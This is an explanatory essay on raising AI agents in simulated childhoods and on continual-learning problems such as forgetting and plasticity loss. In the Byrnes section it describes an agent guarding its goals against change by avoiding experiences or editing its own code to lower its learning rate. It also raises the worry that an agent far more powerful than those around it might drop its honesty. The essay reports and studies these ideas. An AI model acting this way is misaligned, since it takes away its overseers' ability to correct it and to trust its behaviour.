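In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes a continuous upbringing for AI agents. He expects advanced AI to resemble the brain, and he wants to test designs by letting agents grow up in simulated societies. The worlds would be low-tech or magical, so that the agents had no concept of a computer and would not suspect that they lived in one. Human judges would score how much each agent served the interests of others, but the agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please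 the judges.

Cannell thinks that young agents have to start out selfish. A newborn learner gets few useful rewards from the world, so he would start it with a drive for empowerment, the ability to influence its own future, and he groups curiosity with this drive. As the agent learns to predict other agents, it also forms an internal model of what they want. At some point in development, the design connects that model to the agent's own motives, and concern for others gradually replaces the selfish drive. A change that comes too soon may stunt the agent's learning or rest on a poor understanding of other people, while one that comes too late could produce a powerful and selfish adult.

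An agent's alignment score should therefore fluctuate, especially early on, and he notes that kind adults may once have been selfish children. A single early measurement could lead researchers to reject a good design. He asks for many evaluations during development and, for the most promising designs, a final test in which the winner of the simulated world must choose between lasting power and giving up its life to bring the other agents back.

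Nobody has run this experiment, so the fluctuations remain a prediction. The virtual fish grouped more tightly as they aged, but they had no altruism to measure. The prediction also lets researchers attribute any bad score to youth. It becomes testable only if they state beforehand when childhood ends and which score at that point would count as failure.

Cannell wants to preserve development within a society, but he is willing to give up much of the continuity of an individual life. To save computer memory, he would let copies of an agent live in parallel worlds and share most of what they learn, so each would learn far faster than its own experience allowed. He would also end unproductive worlds and branch promising ones.

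David Jilk puts more weight on care. In *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an entry for an essay prize on the future of AI, he argues that no formula for reward could capture human interests. He thinks an artificial general intelligence (a machine with broad human-like abilities) is more likely to be aligned if its builders model it on humans throughout, then educate and rear it much like a child in a supportive environment. Built-in drives that promote social contact may also be necessary for intelligence to develop at all, since they bring the young agent into contact with those it learns from.

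Jilk presents an argument without experiments, and the wolves and chimpanzees raised in human homes show that affection has limited effect when an animal's innate drives differ from ours. But those animals are not evidence against rearing an agent that has the right drives. For such an agent, the caregiver's character and the length of the relationship could matter a great deal, and a test that replaces the caregiver every thousand steps would not measure the effect of either.

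### Continuity in pieces

Defenders of episodes can reply that an experiment needs only the continuities its drive depends on. In the betrayal example, the experimenter could restore the room every 1,000 steps but reload B's memory, so B would start the next episode still cold. If the learning algorithm also carried A's expectations across the boundary, A would lose the full 3,150 for a theft at step 900, and bringing food would work. By the test that Meinert and colleagues propose, the boundary would then matter much less.

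Their account of online learning also supports this reply. An agent can learn by changing its weights, its memory or some other lasting internal state, as long as new evidence can still influence its later behaviour. They accept that an agent might acquire a general method of adapting and then use it with fixed weights for the rest of its life. Such an agent could learn in short episodes how to deal with partners, and keep a lasting record of each partner. The Forager results partly support this. Among the frozen agents, those with a recurrent network or a simple memory of past rewards did better than the rest, but worse than their counterparts that went on learning.

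But the experimenter has to know in advance what to preserve. Suppose a third agent, C, saw A take the food, and the program saves B's memory but not C's. A then loses B's friendship but keeps its good reputation with C. An experimenter studying a drive for reputation would notice the omission. One studying a drive for company might not, and would never learn that the same drive makes an agent careful about witnesses. Saving C's memory as well would fix the missing reputation effect, but the box B helped to open is full again, which gives A and B a reason to cooperate that A's greed should have removed.

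## The case that later experience outweighs childhood

Both camps assume that the form of a simulated childhood affects the adult. Byrnes doubts that the effect is large. In January 2026 he revised his account of how a machine with human-like social drives would acquire its values, adding that programmers would control only part of its training. Programmers are used to choosing the training environment, but if an agent never stops learning, they choose only its childhood. After that, it keeps learning from a world that nobody designed for it.

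He compares the programmers to parents, who often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home. After years in a distant city, the child finds that other habits and beliefs fit better, whether the parents like it or not. Anyone who wants an agent to be well-meaning after a long time in the real world should therefore, as a starting point, "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because the agent will settle into whatever suits its reward function and present surroundings.

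### Learning that never stops

The argument rests on two earlier posts about people. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes contrasts two stories of development. In one, children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In the other, people keep learning, so they acquire one set of habits with their parents, another with friends and another as adults, because the same innate rewards favour different habits in different company. He thinks the second story is usually right, with exceptions such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

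His explanation is that a long life keeps "shaking the jar". As people move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living, including some that their upbringing had kept them from seeing or had made unattractive, and they keep the ones that feel natural. As evidence, he cites the fading of parental influence after children grow up and rapid cultural changes, such as the shift in American opinion on gay marriage. The cultural evidence is weaker because, although it shows that adults can change, two adults who both change their minds may still differ in ways that go back to childhood.

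He also thinks parents are poor trainers, even while the child is at home. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded immediately for each one, perhaps thousands of times a day. Parents give praise a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy it. A caregiver in a simulation would have the same handicap. It could influence what happens to the young agent, but the agent's own drives would determine which events were rewarding.

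### Twins and adopted children

The second post, *Heritability* (2025), sets out the statistics. Researchers compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary. They divide the variation in a trait into a genetic part A, a part C that comes from growing up in the same family, and a remainder E. If r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest model gives

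A = 2(r₁ − r₂), C = 2r₂ − r₁, E = 1 − r₁

With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, A and E are each 0.5 and C is zero. Byrnes reports that this is roughly the usual result for adult traits in rich countries. The simple model can understate C when genes act in combination, because fraternal twins share far fewer gene combinations than single genes. Adoption studies avoid that problem, so he relies on them. They also tend to find a C near zero, since adult adoptive siblings are not much more alike than strangers.

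A small C supports the claim that ordinary differences between homes have little lasting effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of conditions that every home in the sample provides. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* gives the example of speech, which a child can learn in almost any family but not without one. A simulated infant raised alone in an empty chamber is far outside the range of conditions that the adoption studies cover.

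The large E suggests that an adult's character is hard to predict from their drives. Identical twins presumably start with nearly the same drives and grow up in the same home and society, yet they still differ a good deal. Some of this variation is measurement error and some is luck, such as which twin meets the friend who leads to a good job. Researchers have not managed to trace the variation to measurable differences in parenting, teachers or friends. Simulated agents with the same drive can also turn out differently.

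A trait can also be heritable without coming from an innate reward. A reader who commented on the 2023 post pointed out that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may learn to be anxious from that experience. The genes would then affect temperament through the body. In a simulation, the equivalent mistake would be to attribute an agent's temperament to an innate drive when it came from giving the agent short legs.

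### Where Byrnes expects childhood to last

Byrnes calls his starting point oversimplified. People from very different cultures and religions differ systematically in their ideas of a good life, and extreme deprivation, as in the Romanian orphanages, does lasting harm. If people had unlimited time and knew every culture, they might all drift to the one that suited them best, but their time is limited.

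*Heritability* offers an explanation of which differences in upbringing have lasting effects. By adulthood, everyone has tried being dishonest or vain and knows whether it appeals to them, so parents can do little about such traits. But a child raised in an obscure town or by a parent with an obscure hobby knows of a possibility that most people never meet. Childhood also sets defaults. Growing up in the same family strongly affects which political party people identify with, but has little effect on how liberal or conservative they are. In reinforcement learning, never meeting a possibility is a problem of incomplete exploration, because a learner cannot come to prefer what it has never tried. Another commenter on the 2023 post thought this problem could apply much more widely, because the space of possible lives is so large that reaching a distant part of it might take longer than a lifetime.

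Artificial agents could hold on to their early desires more firmly than people do. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes how an agent might protect its desires from further learning. People do this in a small way when they refuse an addictive drug. An agent that understood itself could avoid any experience likely to change its goals, or edit its own code to lower its learning rate. Byrnes expects agents with plans for the distant future to have a strong motive to do this. He gives the example of a man years into a campaign against nuclear weapons, who would refuse a drug that left him content with the world as it is. Byrnes does not consider this outcome inevitable, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

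The simple agents in current experiments can do this only by accident. For example, an agent that learned early to avoid strangers may never get close enough to one to learn anything else about them.

Byrnes's theory of compassion includes a similar limit on learning. He proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings from real encounters, and that this learning pauses when nobody is there. The learned model still responds to the thought of someone suffering, so people do not unlearn compassion in solitude. On this account, a long period alone should leave the learned part of the drive unchanged, and only being with people again could revise it.

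Finally, he cares about childhood because he expects a powerful agent to take irreversible actions quickly. If it does something permanent in its first week among adults, the character it would have settled into ten years later matters little.

### Learning by watching

Byrnes thinks that raising a machine in a loving human family would probably work if the machine had the right social drives. He doubts that it is necessary, because he believes children learn more from watching people than from interacting with them. In his account, children actively choose whom to watch, guess what those people will do next and practise alone afterwards. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that adults in most cultures seldom teach children directly, and that when they do, it is mainly to manage the children's behaviour.

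However, Lancy's evidence is about teaching, and a child who isn't taught may still spend all day playing, quarrelling and making up with other children.

If Byrnes is right, a simulated childhood could consist largely of recordings. He has video in mind, which a machine much faster than a brain could watch at its own speed, without waiting for people to answer. Programmers could also label which characters deserve admiration, whereas parents can't control whom their children look up to. In an experiment on drives, recordings would let every agent see exactly the same childhood.

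Byrnes thinks two rewards underlie much of human kindness. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at the thought that a friend feels good, and discomfort at the thought that a friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feeling is about oneself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that watching videos can produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a recording has an opinion of the viewer. He would therefore add conversations with live people who can judge what the agent does.

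This qualification matters a great deal for the argument about resets. Byrnes's emphasis on watching makes continuity easier to provide for sympathy, but it barely weakens the case for lasting partners for approval and reputation, where that case is strongest.

### Viteri's defence of nurture

The alignment researcher Scott Viteri argued in 2023 that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. He counted transistors, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) as nature, and the training data and procedure as nurture. He observed that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights. He also expected two networks of different design to behave much alike if they had learned the same data equally well. He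 thought capable minds would tend towards cooperative values because large projects require cooperation, and he concluded that alignment researchers should act as good parents.

Byrnes objected in the comments that a learner gets nothing from its environment until something inside the learner turns events into rewards or errors. He imagined a robot that wanders through a family home until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. The robot has the same home as a child but learns only chess. A system trained to predict the next frame of a video would learn when other people say they are hungry, but would ignore its own hunger signal because that signal does not help the prediction. An exact copy of a sociopath's brain, raised with love in an ordinary neighbourhood, would presumably grow up to be a sociopath.

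Viteri accepted that programmers must build something in, though he thought a little would be enough. He narrowed his claim to agents above some unspecified level of competence. Byrnes answered that cruel people can be extremely competent, which leaves the narrower claim with little support.

Byrnes and Viteri disagree partly because they classify the reward rule differently. Byrnes treats it as the core of an agent's nature, while Viteri seems to count it as part of the training procedure, and so as nurture. Byrnes has the stronger argument about whether drives are needed, but that does not settle how much childhood matters, since adult life is nurture too. His claim about adulthood does not apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, because it has no later learning to outweigh its early learning.

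### Measuring where an agent settles

Suppose two groups of agents have the same drive. One group grows up among generous partners and leaves them 60% of the food it finds, and the other grows up among thieves and leaves 20%. Both then enter the same adult world, where agents with this drive eventually settle at 30%. If the effect of childhood fades at a steady rate, the share left after t steps is

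x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*)e^(−t/τ)

where x₀ is the share at the end of childhood, x* is the settled share, and τ is the time in which the early difference shrinks to 37% of its size. Let τ be five million steps. An experimenter who tests at the end of childhood finds 60% and 20%. One who adds a million steps of adult life finds about 55% and 22%, and is hardly better informed. After 15 million steps the groups are at 31% and 30%.

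These figures are invented, and nobody knows τ for any social habit, or whether the decline is so smooth. But the example shows why a short run can predict the adult as badly as a long childhood with no adult experience after it. Extending the childhood from one million steps to ten million would not help if the agent never left it. The virtual birds and fish were tested with frozen weights, so those tests could not have shown any fading. Freezing the weights assumes that a child learns and then stops changing.

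The adult world in the test also has to resemble the one the agent will enter. In *Notes*, Byrnes worries that decency among people depends partly on the chance of getting caught, and could collapse in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. He thinks pride in one's honesty might survive that imbalance of power, but only in some designs. A test among equals would not reveal whether an agent was honest out of pride or because it might get caught.

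A difference between the two groups that stopped shrinking while both were still learning would be evidence against Byrnes's view. He could reply that the agents had never tried the alternative, or had protected their early desires, but if those replies are always available, no result could count against the view. The experimenter should therefore make every agent live for a while among partners with the other group's habits. If the agents raised among thieves become generous and stay generous, their childhood had only kept them from trying generosity. If they try generosity, receive more reward from it and still return to their old habits, childhood has outweighed later experience. Before concluding this, the experimenter would need to show that the agents could still learn, because a network that had lost that ability would also keep its first habits.

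## Forgetting and loss of the ability to learn over long runs

A network that has lost plasticity keeps its first habits, which can make the effects of childhood look more lasting than they are. Catastrophic forgetting can make them look less lasting. If an agent raised by a devoted caregiver ignores the caregiver after a long absence, training on other partners may simply have overwritten the weights that held the early lessons, even though the result looks like support for Byrnes's view that later life outweighs childhood.

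### How new lessons overwrite old ones

An agent learns to greet its caregiver, which goes best when it walks straight up. Later it learns to bargain with peers, which goes best when it hangs back and waits for an offer. A very small network could control both skills with one output, the agent's eagerness to approach:

eagerness = a × person + b × tall

The input *person* is 1 for anybody the agent meets, *tall* is 1 only for the caregiver, and a and b are the network's weights. The correct eagerness is 1 for a greeting and 0 for bargaining. Training compares the output with the correct value and changes each weight in proportion to its input, so a weight does not change when its input is 0.

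Both weights start at 0. While the caregiver is the agent's only company, both inputs are always 1, so a and b rise equally until each reaches 0.5 and the greeting is perfect. Then the agent moves in with its peers. Its eagerness towards them is 0.5, which is too high. Because no peer is tall, training can correct this only by changing a, which it lowers to 0. When the caregiver comes back, the agent's eagerness is 0 + 0.5, so it stops halfway, even though nothing bad has happened between them.

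The network could have handled both greeting and bargaining without error at a = 0 and b = 1. But the time with peers produced no errors that would raise b. If the caregiver had visited regularly, the combined errors from the two activities would have moved the weights to those values. Large networks have the same problem because many of their weights serve several skills.

An experimenter who trains in episodes can alternate caregivers and peers so that the learner keeps receiving both kinds of error. In a single life, the learner tends to spend long periods with one or the other and has to learn without that alternation. Meinert and colleagues add that the problem also affects agents that don't use neural networks. An agent that keeps a table of each action's value also has to overwrite old estimates to keep up with the present.

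They also distinguish forgetting from two things that resemble it. An agent's performance may drop sharply when its circumstances change and then recover, and an experimenter who tests only at the end of each stage would miss the drop. An agent may also keep an old skill but fail to recognise when to use it. For example, an agent that haggles with its caregiver instead of greeting them might still know how to greet, and a clearer cue, such as the caregiver's voice, might bring the greeting back at once.

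### What it costs to keep old skills

Replay is the most direct remedy. The agent stores some of its experience and mixes it into later training, so that old greetings keep producing errors while it learns to bargain. In the small network above, this would give a = 0 and b = 1. Meinert and colleagues describe a replay method called CLEAR, which learns from present experience while also training on stored experience, partly by imitating its own earlier behaviour. In runs that cycled through several tasks, CLEAR kept its earlier performance and learned a new test task about as fast late in the run as early on. Those runs used episodes and a small family of tasks, and did not test whether the agent could give up old behaviour that had become wrong.

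Replay takes storage and computing time, both of which keep growing if the agent replays its whole past. A social agent's records also show its partners as they used to be, so a stored scene may teach it that a sister shares food long after she has stopped. Stored rewards go out of date too, because under the nearness drive described earlier, the same scene earns more once a near-stranger has become an old companion. The experimenter therefore has to recompute the rewards of stored scenes with the agent's current familiarity scores, or the agent will train on outdated rewards.

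Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, needs no stored scenes. When the agent has learned skill A, the method records the value of every weight and an estimate of its importance. While the agent learns skill B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The first term, L_B, is the ordinary error on skill B. In the sum, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of learning A, and the squared difference measures how far it has moved. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's outputs on skill A depend on that weight, so weights that matter little to A can change almost freely. The number λ sets how important keeping skill A is relative to learning skill B.

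In the greeting example, a and b have the same importance. With λ = 1 and a bargaining error of ½a², training settles at a = 0.25 and b = 0.5. The agent then greets with an eagerness of 0.75 and bargains with an eagerness of 0.25, so it does both jobs passably. With λ = 9, it greets at 0.95 but bargains at 0.45, having barely learned to bargain. EWC misses the solution that does both jobs perfectly because it measures each weight's importance separately and doesn't account for how a rise in b would make up for a fall in a.

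EWC also needs task labels to mark where one skill ends and the next begins, which a continuous childhood doesn't provide. Meinert and colleagues point out that the evidence for EWC on video games relied on scheduled blocks of each game, a way of recognising the current game and a separate store of experience for each. EWC's penalties for changing what was learned also accumulate, so an agent that has consolidated trust in a caregiver would be slow to revise it if the caregiver turned cruel, unless some rule relaxed old penalties.

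Giving each skill its own part of the network prevents interference almost completely. PackNet prunes the network after each task, freezes the weights it keeps and leaves the rest for later tasks. Other methods add a new module or output layer for each task. A fixed network eventually runs out of free weights, and a growing one needs more memory with each skill. Most of these methods also need task labels, and a skill such as greeting people could not develop further once its weights were frozen.

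The foraging agent mentioned earlier, which had a small success learning over one uninterrupted run, used a gentler division. It split its estimate of each action's value into a slow part, which learns what stays true across its experience, and a fast part, which learns temporary corrections for present conditions. It chooses actions using the sum of the two. A social version might keep "this partner is usually kind" in the slow part and "this partner is angry today" in the fast part, but nobody has yet tried this on relationships.

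### Networks that stop learning

A network can keep all its old skills and still lose plasticity. Three changes usually accompany this loss.

One reason a network can lose the ability to learn over a long run is that more of its units become inactive. A unit, the network's basic processing element, adds up its weighted inputs and, in many networks, outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If training has changed its weights so much that the total is negative for everything the agent encounters, the unit always outputs 0. Changing the weights slightly still gives 0, so training has no information about which way to adjust them and leaves them as they are. The unit stays inactive unless its inputs change enough to make the total positive.

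The weights also grow, which tends to slow learning. Large weights can make the error very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so a step small enough to be safe in the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones.

The remaining change is a fall in effective rank, which measures how many really different features a layer of the network provides. Researchers decompose the layer's activity over many inputs into independent patterns, work out each pattern's share pₖ of the total strength, and compute

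effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Four patterns of equal strength give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer in that state may still serve the current task well, but it has little variety to draw on when the task changes. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) followed four types of network through continued training. As training accuracy fell, more units had died or become duplicates of one another. Duplicates are hard to separate because units with identical weights receive identical corrections.

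None of these signs is proof of plasticity loss by itself. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, note that the cause is still unknown, and that for each proposed sign other researchers have constructed cases in which its link to plasticity loss disappears or reverses. *AltNet* therefore treats a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it improves a freshly initialised one.

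### An ant that forgot how to learn

The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), in which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image classifiers on thousands of two-way choices in a row, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. Each task was about as hard as the last, so a fall in accuracy could only mean that the network was learning less well. Networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

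They then used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk forwards. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the ant did well until the first change and then worse after each one. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had gone dormant. The data can shift even in an unchanging environment because a reinforcement learner's behaviour determines what it experiences.

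The collapse at around three million steps is a concern for any long simulated childhood. The virtual birds and fish trained for only one or two million steps, with a learning rate that fell to zero, so they would have shown little of this failure even if they were prone to it. However, the ant result can't be used to predict when a social agent's network would collapse, because network size, learning rate and task all affect the timing. In a handwriting test, Dohare and colleagues found that larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, but still lost some.

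Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, calculated as its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At each update, it replaces a tiny fraction of the units on average, choosing the least useful and giving them new random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does, and they are protected from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful. In one image test, the fraction was one in 100,000, so a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

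In that test, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time. With ordinary training, it ended up five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed the gap. When continual backpropagation was combined with a slight L2 penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, the ant on constant friction kept improving through all 50 million steps. The L2 penalty alone also reduced the loss of learning ability, but it kept the ant's weights so small that the ant could not settle on good behaviour. Several standard tools made the loss worse, including Adam, the default rule for adjusting weights in reinforcement learning.

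Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for their image classifiers by comparing average accuracy over whole runs of 5,000 tasks. Someone raising an agent with only one life would have to choose the replacement rate beforehand, based on shorter runs or the lives of other agents.

### Early loss, noisy worlds and gradual change

More recent work has looked at when networks lose plasticity and what speeds up the loss. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated bodies to walk and run for a million steps, with random noise added to their sensors or movements. They measured plasticity directly with a small test. They took the network's current outputs, added a random offset to each, and gave the network a fixed number of updates to fit the result. If L₀ is the error before those updates and L₁ the error after,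 then

plasticity = (L₀ − L₁)/L₀

The random offsets make L₀ about 0.5. A network that reduces the error to 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that reduces it only to 0.45 scores 0.1.

In the hardest conditions, two difficult bodies with very noisy sensors, the part of the network that estimates future reward lost most of its plasticity very early in training, and noise made the loss worse. On the easiest body, noise instead left networks more plastic, perhaps because it kept them from settling too soon on simple behaviour. The study covered three tasks with five runs for each setting, so the reversal on the easy task deserves as much caution as the main result. Bordne and Biedenkapp also found a separate failure. In the worst case, the estimates of future reward grew without limit, each building on the last, and training never recovered.

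Other agents' responses are noisy, since the same gesture can bring a hug one day and a shove another. If the result carries over, a young social agent could lose much of its plasticity early in its childhood, when a developmental psychologist would expect its experiences to matter most.

How abruptly a world changes may also matter. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network on images whose labels they repeatedly reshuffled. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 rounds. When they blended each set of labels into the next in small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They suggest that an abrupt change leaves the weights far from any good solution, while a gradual one moves the solution slowly enough for training to follow.

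Published failures might exaggerate the danger to a simulated childhood, because a child's company mostly changes gradually. But Liu and Mou studied only images and text, not agents. Dohare and colleagues saw plasticity decline in a prediction task whose inputs changed one small piece at a time, and their simulated ant's performance collapsed even on a floor that never changed. An experimenter can still take the easy precaution of letting new playmates overlap with old ones. Replacing every partner at once, as some world resets do, might cause some of the damage the experimenter later tries to explain.

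*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) finds that when agents learn from a store of past experience, the learning signal weakens in inverse proportion to the length of training. It proposes drawing on old experiences less often than recent ones, which improved typical scores by 13.7 to 30.1% across several sets of tasks. This method does not directly change the weights, but it makes replay less effective against forgetting, because the oldest records, which include the caregiver of early childhood, are replayed less often.

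### Four hundred million steps, in short pieces

The longest run in this literature comes from McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*. They argue that replacing a unit outright jolts the network, and that repeated jolts can themselves bring about a collapse. Their method pulls units part of the way back towards fresh random weights, by an amount that depends on how useful each one is:

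r = ρ × min(2σ(−κ(u − 1)), 1)

Here u is the unit's usefulness relative to the average of its layer, σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, κ sets how sharply the method separates useful units from useless ones, and ρ is the maximum pull towards new weights. With the recommended ρ of 0.015 and κ of 16, a unit of average or lower usefulness moves 1.5% of the way towards new weights each time, while a unit 20% more useful than average moves about 0.1%.

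They tested it for 400 million steps on a similar ant, whose floor changed every 20 million steps. They defined a collapse as a drop in score of at least 8,000 points from an earlier peak, lasting at least four million steps. The partial method was the only one compared that had no collapses in its 15 runs. With ordinary training, the ants' average final score was below zero. With a threshold of 4,000 points, the partial method was still the only one without a collapse, but at 10,000 two rival methods also had none, partly because methods with lower peaks have less room to fall.

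McCutcheon and colleagues also ran a sequence of robot-arm tasks. Continual backpropagation finished with a score of 0.100, below 0.167 for plain Adam and 0.200 for their own method. The comparison had only five runs per method, but it suggests that a remedy that works on one body may worsen performance on another.

These 400 million steps came from 2,048 copies of the ant running side by side, not from one long life. Each copy contributed about 195,000 steps, in episodes of 1,000, and one network learned from all of them. The copies supplied more varied experience than a single creature would have. This probably made learning steadier, since McCutcheon and colleagues found that collecting more experience before each update delayed the collapse of ordinary training. Dohare and colleagues also trained their ants in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

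There is less evidence from runs without resets. In the mushroom world described earlier, ordinary PPO got steadily worse over ten million uninterrupted steps, while a version with a recurrent network did not. Meinert and colleagues describe simulated hoppers and ants that kept running without a reset as their target speed changed, though these agents started with a prepared dataset and were given the reward function. All of these agents learned alone. No published run has followed one agent among lasting partners for tens of millions of steps while testing whether it kept old relationships, revised them when partners changed and could still form new ones. Partners that are also learning could themselves forget or lose the ability to learn, which would make the results harder to interpret.

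### When damage looks like growing up

Plasticity also declines in healthy animals. In *Rethinking Continual Learning for Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Parisi and Kanan (2019) describe how the brain stabilises after its critical periods but can still reorganise on a smaller scale. They suggest building such periods into artificial learners. A simulated agent that attaches to its first companions and later ignores newcomers would therefore seem to have a working critical period, but the same behaviour could come from a network whose units have died. Early, rapid loss of plasticity of the kind Bordne and Biedenkapp measured would also produce the expected timing, with strong learning at the start and little afterwards.

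Forgetting can also look like normal development. An agent that stops running to greet its caregiver may have become independent, or learning to bargain may have overwritten the greeting. If the agent later starts running to the caregiver again, the experimenter might mistake relearning for a reconciliation.

The experimenter can separate these explanations by branching, or saving the agent's full state and continuing it as several copies. Each copy takes a different test while the original continues undisturbed. The table gives the results expected if the agent has stopped forming attachments because a built-in period has closed, or because of one of the two faults.

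| Test | Closed period for attachment | Damaged network | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring back the first partner | Attachment remains | Attachment may remain | Attachment is weak, but may return quickly |
| Introduce a new partner | No attachment | None, or a slow and weak one | Attachment forms |
| Teach a skill unrelated to company | Normal learning | Slow learning or none | Normal learning |
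| Raise a second group with a method that preserves plasticity | Attachment stops at the same age | Attachments keep forming | Old attachments still fade |

The unrelated skill is the most informative test, provided that it uses the same senses and is about as hard as recognising a new companion. Learning to press a coloured lever for food would reveal little if damage had impaired the agent's ability to tell faces apart. To supplement this test, Bordne and Biedenkapp's plasticity measure can be applied separately to the parts of the network that choose actions, estimate future reward and recognise partners. Counting dormant units takes little compute and is worth doing throughout the run, but a high count calls for further tests, since it does not by itself establish that the agent has lost the ability to learn.

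Dohare and colleagues retrained a network from scratch at every stage of their image test, which showed how much of the growing difficulty came from the task and how much from the learner. In a simulated childhood, if an older agent fails to form an attachment to a stranger, the experimenter would put a newly initialised agent in the same room with the same stranger. If the new agent also fails, the problem is the stranger or the room. If it succeeds, the older agent has changed, but the comparison can't show whether a sensitive period for attachment has closed or the network is damaged.

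The table also assumes that the built-in period affects only attachment. If a designer closes the period by freezing all the weights, as the Wood laboratory did before its tests, the agent will fail to learn the unrelated skill too. In that case, the experimenter can change when the period is scheduled to close. If closing it half a million steps later delays the end of attachment by the same amount, the schedule is the likely cause. The experimenter can also give two groups the same schedule in steps but a different number of weight updates per step. A built-in period should end at the same step in both groups, whereas damage that accumulates with training should appear sooner in the group with more updates.

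### Why weight resets are an awkward cure

Resetting a whole network restores its plasticity but erases its skills. Maheshwari and colleagues' method, AltNet, avoids the sudden drop in performance by keeping two networks. One acts while the other learns from a shared store of the first one's experience. At regular intervals, AltNet resets the acting network, which becomes the learner, and the trained network starts acting. In runs of a million steps on simulated bodies, AltNet beat an ordinary learner by about 38% and plain periodic resets by about 12% on a measure that averages performance over training.

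This trade-off suits a robot that has to walk, but it changes what a simulated childhood experiment is about. With one update per step, the networks in those runs swapped every 100,000 steps, so no network was more than 200,000 steps old. After a million steps, an agent raised this way would know its early childhood only from stored records, drawn in random order. Whether it met its caregiver before or after its first enemy would hardly affect its current network, yet the order of experience is what a study of childhood is meant to vary.

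Smaller resets do the same thing more slowly. At the rate used in the image test, continual backpropagation replaces about 5,000 units per million updates in a layer of 512, or about ten times the number of units in the layer. It replaces the units with the lowest running usefulness scores. A silent unit's score drops by 1% per update, so a unit that responds only to the caregiver would lose more than 99% of its score during an absence of 500 updates. Meinert and colleagues note that the method does nothing to protect abilities the agent isn't currently using. The partial method has a similar bias, because it judges a unit by how strongly present experience is changing it. At 1.5% per pull, about 46 pulls would erase half of an idle unit's original weights. A treatment meant to keep an agent able to love new people could therefore make it forget an absent parent.

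An L2 penalty causes no sudden changes, but it also shrinks idle weights. Whatever the treatment, the comparison group needs it too, and the experimenter should occasionally bring back an absent partner to test what the learner has retained.

Weight resets are more useful as a test on a copy, which leaves the original with its whole history and able to go on living. The experimenter can copy an agent that has stopped forming attachments, reset the copy's weights, and retrain it on the agent's stored experience, while leaving any built-in schedule at the point it had reached. If the copy then forms an attachment to a stranger whom the original ignores, the schedule cannot be what stopped the original. If the copy also ignores the stranger, damage to the weights is an unlikely explanation.

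## Partners who change while the agent learns

An agent may treat its companions differently as it grows older because they have changed, even if its network still works perfectly. Siblings learn, caregivers lose patience, and one playmate replaces another. These changes make the environment non-stationary for the agent. The behaviour that used to earn the most reward stops doing so, even though the room and the agent's drive have stayed the same.

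### Why the best reply keeps moving

The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, is a numerical example of the problem. The table shows the agent's reward in the version in *LOQA* (2024), a paper on training agents to cooperate. The partner's reward follows the same rule.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1 | −3 |
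| Agent defects | 0 | −2 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent earns one point more by defecting. Two players who meet once will therefore both defect and get −2 each, although they could have had −1 each. Repeated play changes this, because the partner can respond. Suppose the partner looks only at the agent's last move, and cooperates with probability p if the agent cooperated and q if it defected. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point now. It also raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q, and a cooperating partner is worth 2 points more than a defecting one. An agent that values the next round as much as this one should therefore cooperate whenever

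2(p − q) > 1

The values of p and q change as a partner learns. The next table gives the agent's average reward per round at three stages of an imaginary partner's life.

| Partner's attitude | p | q | If the agent always cooperates | If the agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns favours | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Trusts everyone | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Trusts nobody | 0.3 | 0.1 | −2.4 | −1.8 |

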